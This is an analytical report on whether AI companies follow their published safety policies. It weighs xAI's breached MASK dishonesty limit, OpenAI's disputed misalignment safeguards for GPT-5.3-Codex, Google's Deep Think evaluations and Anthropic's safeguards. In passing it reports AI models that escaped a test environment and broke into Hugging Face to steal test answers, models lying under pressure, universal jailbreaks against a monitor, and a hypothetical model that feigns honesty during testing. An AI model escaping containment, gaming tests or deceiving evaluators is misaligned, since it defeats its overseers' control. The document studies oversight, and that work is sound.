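Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should move an analyst. To choose between a governing policy and one for show, the analyst multiplies the old odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the policy governs ÷ chance of the evidence if it is for show)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an analyst sees a 50 percent chance that a company's policy governs what it does, and the company then publishes a system card on time. A company might do that 90 percent of the time if its policy governs and 70 percent of the time if the policy is for show, since a punctual report takes little effort and looks good. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.7, or about 1.3, so the probability that the policy governs rises only to 56 percent.

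Suppose the company delays a launch because its safeguards aren't ready, while a rival launches. The chance of this might be 0.5 if the policy governs the company's decisions and 0.05 if it is for show, so the delay multiplies the odds that the policy governs decisions by ten. Together with the system card, it brings those odds to about 13 to 1, or a probability of 93 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two items are independent, meaning that once we know which explanation is true, seeing one item doesn't make the other more or less likely. That may not hold here, since a company that postpones a launch has more time to finish its system card. If the delay guaranteed an on-time card under both explanations, the card would add no evidence and the answer would be 91 percent. Counting the same decision twice is a much worse mistake. An analyst who treated the delay and the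 blog post announcing it as separate evidence would multiply by ten twice and reach 99 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.05. Companies postpone launches for many reasons, including bugs and a shortage of chips, and citing safety makes them look good. If a company with a policy for show would announce a "safety" delay a quarter of the time, the delay only doubles the odds, and the two items together give 72 percent. Analysts should put more effort into finding out why a launch was delayed than into refining the arithmetic.

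The calculation behind the 93 percent also leaves out the other two explanations. The table below gives each of the four a starting probability of 25 percent and uses the same two items of evidence.

| Explanation | Chance of a punctual system card | Chance of a costly delay | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing | 0.90 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Fair-weather | 0.90 | 0.05 | 7% |
| For show | 0.70 | 0.05 | 5% |
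| Overreaching | 0.60 | 0.25 | 22% |

The policy is still about 13 times as likely to govern the company's decisions as to be for show, but the probability that it governs them is now only 66 percent. Most of the remaining probability goes to the possibility that the company means well but can't carry out its policy, because such a company might also delay a launch. An analyst who considers only whether the company is sincere or cynical will tend to overestimate how much evidence a delay provides.

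The absence of delays is also evidence, if the company had an occasion to delay. Using the numbers above, if we start with a 50 percent probability that the policy governs the company's decisions rather than being for show, learning that the company never delayed lowers that probability to 34 percent. The drop is modest because we assumed that even a company with a governing policy would hold back only half the time.

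### The case of xAI's limit on lying

In its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) promised to deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK stayed below 50 percent. This promise was unusually easy to check. MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie about a fact, then asks about the same fact neutrally, and compares the answers. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model tells the tourist yes and later answers no to the neutral question, it has lied.

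An analyst first has to establish which version of the policy was in force. xAI's February draft (xAI, 2025) covered only future models "not currently in development". xAI later reported that Grok Code Fast 1 began training in about September 2024, so the draft would not have covered it. The August framework dropped that restriction and applied to "AI models such as Grok".

Saved copies of a company's documents can reveal unannounced edits. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, xAI edited its Grok 4 model card on August 21 or 22 to remove the UK AI Security Institute's name from a passage about outside testing. The company did not announce the change and left the "last updated" date at August 20.

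The framework contained two numerical limits. Besides the one on lying, xAI promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit is harder to check, because xAI wrote the questions with a partner and keeps them private. xAI also didn't say whether the limit applies when users try to trick the model, which could make a large difference. For a later model, Grok 4.1, xAI reported that its input filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests, and 20 percent when the requests included an attack on the filter. The model might still refuse some of the requests the filter missed, so its answer rates could be lower.

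The limit on lying may have an exception. Near the end of the framework, xAI wrote that it was "conceivable" that, for some types of release, the benefits of deploying a model might outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was giving trusted defenders a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

**Indicators.** A reader on August 20 could have used the text alone to work out what to watch for. If xAI used the limit to make decisions, it would hold back or retrain any model that scored 50 percent or more, or openly invoke the exception. If xAI followed the limit only when convenient, it would make cheap fixes and avoid expensive ones. If xAI had adopted the limit only for appearances, it would release the model anyway and say little about the limit. If xAI had promised more than it could deliver, the most likely signs would be missing or botched tests, and perhaps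 an admission that it had fallen short.

Less than a week later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new programming model that was already available to users. xAI had tested the final version before release, so it knew the result when it shipped the model. The card didn't mention the limit.

xAI wrote that the score did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the score, since that training taught the model to answer anything short of a clearly prohibited request. It also argued that the model posed little risk overall because it was less capable than Grok 4 in biology, chemistry and hacking.

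This argument is fairly plausible as a claim about safety, since a weak coding model that plays along with a silly question about mammoths is probably not close to escaping human control. But it doesn't show that xAI followed its rule, because the framework made no exception for a model's purpose or for weak models. Elsewhere in the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running the tests. Gallagher adds in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that loss of control may be a greater risk in coding agents than in chatbots, because agents act on their own.

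The clause about benefits outweighing risks is a better defense, and the critics tend to overlook it. But xAI never cited the clause or explained what benefit justified the release, and the model's wide commercial availability was not much like the example of trusted defenders. If the clause covers any release that xAI considers worthwhile, the limit never prohibited anything.

The next model, Grok 4 Fast, is just as informative and has had less attention. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) reported 47 percent when the model reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't. Grok 4 Fast is a general model, so the reply about coding does not apply. xAI could say that the limit refers to a model's usual mode, since the framework didn't address models with two modes, but it offered both modes to customers.

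xAI also found a very cheap way to reduce the lying. A short instruction telling Grok 4 Fast to be truthful brought the rate down to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without. The company wrote that the system prompt it deployed, which is the standing instruction a model receives before every conversation, did not contain an explicit instruction of this kind. It recommended that developers who needed truthful answers add one themselves. Yet the framework, a month earlier, had listed such an instruction among xAI's safeguards and described it as something the company already did.

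This counts against the fair-weather explanation, which predicts that a company will at least make the easy fixes. Adding the sentence would have closed more than half of the gap between the mode without reasoning and the limit, though the mode would still have been over it.

xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. The results table in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a dishonesty rate of 49 percent with reasoning, one point under xAI's limit of 50 percent. Without reasoning, the rate was four points under the limit. Gallagher describes the 49 percent figure as an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". But xAI calculates honesty as 100 percent minus the rate of lying, so a model with an honesty rate of 49 percent would have lied 51 percent of the time and exceeded the limit.

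| Model | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 46% | Yes |

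A one-point margin could be due to chance. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, a model with a true lying rate of 50 percent would score 49.0 percent or lower in roughly a quarter of tests. The text of the card is also a little misleading. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest lowers the rate at which it lies, but its table shows both versions of Grok 4.1 lying more than Grok 4. Both could be true if Grok 4.1 lied even more before that training, but xAI gave no figure for this.

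Grok 4.1's score is weak evidence either that xAI had started to obey its limit or that it had tuned the model to score just under it. Grok 4 and the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast had already scored in the forties, so a similar result was likely whether or not xAI was considering the limit.

AI Lab Watch, Gallagher and the technology news site The Information all concluded that xAI had broken its policy by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. These accounts should be weighed as one piece of evidence because all three rest on the number in xAI's own model card. The Information's report, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, relied on company documents and cited AI Lab Watch.

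It is still good evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a result that embarrasses it. xAI does make testing mistakes, and it admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that an earlier refusal test, which was supposed to cover several languages, had used only English prompts. But only an error of more than 20 points would bring Grok Code Fast 1 within the limit, while an error of one point could put Grok 4.1 over it. We should therefore be much surer that xAI exceeded its limit in August than that it met the limit in November.

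The limit on lying very likely did not govern the release of Grok Code Fast 1, and the evidence for this deserves high confidence. For illustration, suppose a company whose policy governs its releases would release a model that exceeded the limit one time in 20, and a company whose policy is for show would do so half the time. If both kinds of company were equally likely at the start, the release would lower the probability that the policy governs from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

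The reason xAI didn't follow the limit is less certain. The company may have overreached, since AI Lab Watch reports that it had only a few safety staff. But those staff ran the test and reported the result, and the company didn't act on it. That failure fits better with a policy written for show, as does the lack of any mention of the limit in either model card. The decision to publish the 71.9 percent figure fits less well, because a company concerned only with appearances could have left it out. A policy for show is the most likely of the four explanations for this limit, though with low confidence. xAI's later conduct might have helped settle the question, but a follow-up version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, published about a week after the original, reports that xAI had not replied.

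None of this shows that xAI's models were dangerous, or that keeping to the limit would have made them safe. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The test measures whether a model lies under pressure, while the greater worry is a model that has goals of its own and behaves honestly during testing so that its developers will deploy it. Such a model would pass. The 50 percent limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63 percent of the questions and was honest on only 14 percent. These are good objections to the rule's adequacy, but they also make the episode stronger evidence about authenticity, because xAI ​didn't keep to an undemanding rule that it wrote for itself.

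### Where the comparison with a rival state fails

These tools work differently on an AI company than on the Soviet Union, first because a company can give outsiders more access. Gorbachev accepted weapons inspectors, but he would not have let the CIA attend General Staff meetings. An AI company can show an auditor its test results, internal messages and release decisions under a confidentiality agreement. xAI's framework also claims that its security could stop a motivated thief who isn't backed by a state. The blog AI Lab Watch doubts this, and suggests that xAI let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly without revealing the details. Because a company can grant such access, a refusal is evidence against it, but fairly weak evidence, since sincere companies have trade secrets too.

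A government can also require a developer to follow its own policy and fine it for failing to, whereas no court could order Moscow to produce its war plans. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, its limit was voluntary, because California's governor did not sign the state's AI transparency law until about a month later. In the December version of its framework, xAI (2025) kept the limit and the clause about outweighing benefits, and said that the framework complied with the new law.

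A legal duty to follow a safety policy makes compliance more likely, but a company that holds back a model because it fears a fine has not shown that it would have done so voluntarily. The public may still be better off, since people are safer when a company complies reluctantly than when it means to comply but fails. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise less, so that they have fewer commitments they could break.

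Outsiders get testimony about AI companies sooner, and from more people, than Hines did about Soviet planning. He had to wait for the Cold War to wind down before he could interview Soviet planners, but staff can leave an AI company freely, and many go to competitors or talk to journalists. A former researcher may describe last month's release decision in a podcast. This testimony still needs the care that Hines took, because former employees may hold grudges, own shares in the company, or have seen only part of what happened.

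The most awkward difference is that a company can rewrite its declaration at any time. The Soviets, by contrast, needed two years to withdraw 5,300 tanks, and analysts could count the trains. The framework that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) no longer includes a numerical limit on lying, and the company now decides whether a risk is acceptable by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". A reader who compared Grok Code Fast 1 with this text would find nothing wrong, so the procedure starts by establishing which version was in force.

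xAI changed the measurement as well as the rule. In April 2026, while the limit still applied, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a dishonesty rate of 27 percent on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the company's new trading name, gives 0.67 percent on a regraded version called MASK-Rectified and describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Regrading was a reasonable idea. The new version doesn't count obvious role-play as lying, which answers the complaint about the woolly mammoths. But an outsider can no longer tell how much of the fall from 49 percent to below 1 percent came from more honest models and how much from an easier test. Nor is the new number very settled. Five days after first publishing SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected its MASK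 result, which now stands at 1.90 percent.

Evidence about an AI company can build up much faster than evidence about an army, because the company faces a test of its policy every time it has a model ready to sell. xAI's limit came up three times in its first three months. Soviet nuclear doctrine would have faced its real test only in a war, and it never did.

A company can switch off a safeguard in minutes, and outsiders may not learn of it until the next model card, if at all. They therefore can't count on anything like the weeks of warning that NATO expected before a Soviet attack.

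## Where have companies' actions differed from their published policies?

xAI's limit on lying was a number, so anyone who read the model card could see that the company had exceeded it. Most promises in frontier safety policies are sentences, and a company accused of breaking one can often reply that the sentence means something else. In February 2026, OpenAI and Google released models a week apart, and critics said that each release broke the company's own policy. Both companies denied it.

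The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' promises, made the accusations in both cases. It keeps a public tracker of policy changes and violations, and Gallagher, who writes for the group, argues that companies should not write the standards they are judged by. The group therefore has a reason to interpret every clause against the company, and its accusations need checking against the policies and system cards.

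### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed all three of the company's warning tests. In one of them, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it solved 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. Because of these results, OpenAI could not rule out High capability and treated the model as High as a precaution.

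Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires the developer to secure the model's weights, protect against misuse by customers, and work on better cyberdefense. The fourth duty, which is the one in dispute, is to "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research. The concern is that when a company's own staff use a model skilled at hacking inside the company's network, the model could get around the controls meant to contain it.

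OpenAI put misuse protections in place but did not claim to have met the misalignment standard. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only checked what a model had done afterwards. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which staff argue that a model's safeguards are good enough.

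In a note in the same part of the card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack through a long series of steps without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. These are the passages in OpenAI's framework that bear on the argument:

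| Part of the framework | Content | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy | Critics |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | Describes a model escaping OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | Lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" if the model is also High in any tracked domain | OpenAI, weakly |
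| Claims a safeguards report can make | Includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | Critics |

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, which describes the risk that misalignment safeguards address as one that arises together with autonomy. The separate entry on autonomy would also be partly redundant if High hacking ability were enough to require these safeguards, though it would still matter in biology, where a High rating alone does not require them.

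But the critics have the better case. The duty already has one condition, that the internal deployment be large-scale, so the drafters could easily have added a second about autonomy. The list of claims is even harder for OpenAI to explain, because it lets staff state in the safeguards report that a model can't act alone and offer evidence. That claim would have little use if, as OpenAI reads the framework, only models that can act alone needed a report.

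In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* examined these passages and said that High cyber capability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards. It called the result of its close reading confusing, which helps OpenAI's case a little. But the confusion was mostly about whether autonomy could also trigger the safeguards in other domains, and the commentary described hacking ability as the only clear trigger.

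The Midas Project made its accusation within days of the release, based on the system card and the framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

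OpenAI may have been right that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The model solved none of the problems in one outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But US government testers saw it still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore used two standards of proof, assuming that the model had High hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but that it lacked autonomy because it had not seen evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both questions, it would have written the safeguards report.

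OpenAI probably did not comply with the framework as an ordinary reader would understand it, though the passages on autonomy leave some doubt. It is less clear whether OpenAI was sincere about the framework. It rated the model High without proof and accepted the resulting restrictions on customers, which a company with a policy for show would have had little reason to do. It also disclosed that its monitoring was weak, and critics based their case on that disclosure. But when the rating required a safeguard that OpenAI had not finished building, the company decided that the rule did not apply. OpenAI may follow its policy only when convenient, or it may have promised more than it could deliver.

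The protections against misuse drew no similar criticism, although testers had broken through them. OpenAI's hired testers found a universal jailbreak six times while testing a monitor attached to earlier models. A universal jailbreak is a trick that gets past a safeguard for every harmful request in a sample. The UK AI Security Institute developed one of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the remaining risk was low enough because jailbreaks would be hard to discover and it could still detect and ban the people who used them. That may be right, and a critic could hardly prove a breach, since OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient.

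The first dispute was also a legal one because California law now required OpenAI to follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and promised to make its meaning more explicit in a future version of the framework. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### The July incident and OpenAI's Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model.

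The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI could no longer use a lack of autonomy as its excuse and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. His question was fair, since OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. But the disputed clause covers large-scale internal deployment, and it is unclear whether a safety test counts. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring had focused on the internal use of frontier models and their main training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

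Critics also raised a more serious possibility, which Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*. If either model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI's promise to halt development applied, as it does in biology. A model can reach Critical in two ways:

- It finds and builds working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
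- It devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had reached Critical, but he conceded that the flaws they used might not meet the "all severity levels" test. The second route to Critical has no such test, but people could still dispute whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was new, and the framework defines neither term. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a report.

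In September, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating and called it the first model at that level, so GPT-5.6 Sol had never received that rating. We can't tell from the announcement whether Sol should have, because OpenAI assigns the rating itself.

There was also a smaller gap, in timing. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, its highest threshold, though it did not commit to doing so. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that Astra might have reached that threshold, and eleven days later it was still promising the update. Models may have improved faster than OpenAI foresaw.

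### Google and the updated Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for especially hard reasoning problems. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation had verified the score. Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model, had scored 31.1 percent.

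The September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was in force at the time. Gallagher quotes it as requiring new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any such evaluations for the new Deep Think.

A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said the company had also run "additional safety evaluations", and that these showed the model was safe enough to release. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, which would make Google's first explanation false.

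The two explanations can both be true, since a company might believe that it had no duty to retest and still choose to retest. The rule, as quoted, also requires Google to evaluate the model but not to publish the results. If the additional evaluations covered the risks in the framework and came before the launch, Google complied. But "safety evaluations" could also mean routine checks for offensive content. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the domains that a framework assessment covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, with exploratory work on misalignment. It's unclear from the statement that Gallagher quotes whether the additional evaluations covered any of them.

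The comparison between 31.1 and 84.6 percent uses the baseline Google itself chose, Gemini 3 Pro, when it said that the older model's evaluations were enough. Deep Think is an enhanced reasoning mode, so it should do better than the standard model, and a comparison with the previous Deep Think would probably show a smaller gain. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test dangerous abilities, but the rule isn't limited to abilities already known to be dangerous, since the purpose of retesting is to find out whether they are.

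Google had been more careful with the first version of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that in November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro but held back Deep Think for further safety testing. If that version needed testing beyond what Google had done for Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger one presumably did too.

The increase in performance very probably triggered the rule, but whether Google broke it depends on tests that outsiders have not seen. The claim that Deep Think was secretly a new model is plausible, but the main evidence for it is timing. The evidence is also weaker than in OpenAI's case, because both of Google's explanations reached the public through the group accusing it.

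Google published a revised framework on April 17, 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the revision makes it clearer when and how Google reassesses new versions of a model. That should make future disputes of this kind easier to judge, but it can't settle the one from February.

Google had faced a similar complaint a year earlier, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on April 2, 2025 that the card was coming, but Fortune (2025) reported a week later that it had still not appeared. Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders could not verify that claim then either.

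### Anthropic's test machines

In 2026, Anthropic and an outside partner ran evaluations on machines that were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic told the models they had none. Because of a configuration error, the machines were online, and three Claude models reached the real systems of three organizations.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search its own records. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a business consultant's commentary, adds that the two affected organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic said its standard safeguards, which it had reduced or removed for the tests, would have blocked what happened.

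The error may not have broken any commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which mainly covers assessing and reporting the risks of models. A company can follow that policy and still make a mistake in setting up a test, so the incident is better evidence about competence than about honesty. Competence matters because all safety policies depend on testing, and models with reduced safeguards most need a closed environment. A company that can't tell for three months whether its test machines are online may be unable to keep commitments it made sincerely.

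Anthropic's response counts partly in its favor. It disclosed the incidents before anyone outside the company had caught them, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own. It also said it was discussing an outside review with METR, which would see all the transcripts. But Anthropic had had the records since April and didn't check them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

### Promises from 2023

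In July 2023, before most companies had frontier safety policies, leading AI companies made looser promises to the White House. They said they would test their models for dangers before release, pay outsiders who reported flaws, and do safety research. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reviewed their progress a year later. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

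OpenAI's program of paying people to report flaws excluded problems with its models, even though the commitment covered them. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for some reports about models but not for jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman thought that even a program with large exclusions "arguably complies", because the commitment was so vague. Microsoft and Meta also appeared not to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step toward self-copying.

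In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent. Because the researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, the scores measure openness better than compliance, and a company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly.

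OpenAI made a more specific promise that same July, pledging to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with its work told reporters that the team had never received close to that share.

OpenAI appears to have broken its computing pledge, but the wording gives it some room. It had four years to deliver, and the pledge covered only the computing power it had in mid-2023, which is a small fraction of what it has now. It could also argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to check, and the pledge did not commit the company to publish them. A promise to report the team's computing use each quarter would have been more useful than the large amount pledged.

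OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework also promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company ignored this commitment. It calls the looser wording on outside testing in the 2025 version "weaker but more honest".

### Companies that critics have said less about

Most of the detailed accusations concern OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, but that doesn't show that other developers keep their promises better. None of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese, and a company without a policy can't depart from one. Zhipu AI has not kept the promise it made at Seoul to publish a policy.

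Meta has a policy, but most complaints are about how little the company discloses. Critics said its safety report for the Llama 4 models was too short and lacked detail. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Meta among five companies that had published fuller frameworks. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, said these frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

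Known cases are also a poor measure of how often companies break their policies. The Midas Project looks for violations, but nobody counts how often companies follow inconvenient rules. Critics also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The accusation against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex was based on OpenAI's own system card, and the one against xAI was based on xAI's model card. If either company had published less, it would probably have avoided the accusation.

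## When has following a policy cost a company something?

The best public candidates for a company giving up something significant to follow its safety policy are four cases from 2025 and 2026, three involving Anthropic and one involving OpenAI. In each, we need to know whether the policy's text required the company to act, what the company gave up, and whether it would have done the same without the policy. If it would have, the decision is not evidence about the policy, even if it was sincere and the company gave up a lot.

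### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Until May 2025, Anthropic deployed all its models under the baseline protections in its policy. These included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and defenses against opportunistic thieves. Like OpenAI's early record, this is weak evidence that the company was sincere about its policy, because no model had yet required stricter protections.

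Outsiders often can't tell whether a threshold has affected a release. Suppose one release in ten creates a conflict between the policy and the launch date. As in the earlier example, a company whose policy governs its decisions delays the release in half of those conflicts, and a company whose policy is for show does so in one of twenty. The first company has a 60 percent chance of making ten releases without a delay, and the second has a 95 percent chance. If we initially considered the two kinds of company equally likely, ten releases without a delay would lower the probability that the policy governs decisions from 50 percent to 39 percent. If we knew that none of the ten had created a conflict, that probability would stay at 50 percent.

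### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what its policy then called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This level adds protections against people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and security meant to stop sophisticated thieves who don't work for a state. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. Its policy still required them because Anthropic had not determined that the model was far enough below the threshold.

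Anthropic could probably have avoided the policy's stricter requirements by declaring that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. Its own staff interpreted the tests, so outsiders would have found that claim hard to disprove. Anthropic's decision to admit uncertainty is therefore moderately good evidence that the policy affected what the company did.

The cost is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on the safeguards early, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. This was sensible planning that a good policy should encourage. But because the safeguards were in place when Anthropic released Opus 4, outsiders never learned whether it would have withheld a finished model that lacked them.

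About a week before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights. Such theft is very hard to prevent, and even after the change, Anthropic promised more security than other companies had. But the timing made critics suspect that Anthropic could not meet the old standard.

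They also suspected an earlier breach. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out the need for it. If that happened before Anthropic changed the text, and its security did not yet meet the old standard, Anthropic was out of compliance for a time. To check, an outsider would have to know when Anthropic could no longer rule out the need and what security it had in place that day.

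*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published on the day of the release, made a different complaint. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it had models at ASL-3, but it did not. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was out of date because a later version had changed how the levels worked. That is a good answer to a charge of non-compliance, but it doesn't address the complaint that Anthropic dropped a promise before it had to keep it.

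In this episode, Anthropic accepted new ASL-3 restrictions on misuse that it could have argued its way out of, but it may have lowered the ASL-3 security requirement to a level it could meet.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the general public. Instead, it gave access to selected companies and organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later called the model perhaps the most emblematic example of how undeniable AI's power and risks had become.

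Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling its most capable model to everyone, but it said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The decision is therefore evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put caution ahead of sales, but not that its published policy makes it do so. If anything, it shows that the policy did not cover a danger that the company considered serious enough to withhold a product.

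Anthropic also had other reasons to be careful. If criminals had used the model to attack banks or hospitals, the company could have faced lawsuits and new regulation. Limited access made the model look impressive and let Anthropic build relationships with large customers. Those benefits probably did not make up for all the lost sales, but nobody outside the company can work out the difference.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

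OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra is a better test of a policy, because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI did pause training in the summer of 2026, but the pause began before it gave Astra that rating. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on July 30, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical a week later.

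| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| By July 30 | Paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, after the Hugging Face breach. The pause lasted two weeks. |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. |
| August 18 | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. |
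| August 28 | Restarted that run under new safety and security requirements. |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. |

OpenAI's explanations of the pause differ a little. On August 18, it cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. On September 1, it said more specifically that the two-week pause followed the breach. Altman's remark supports the second account.

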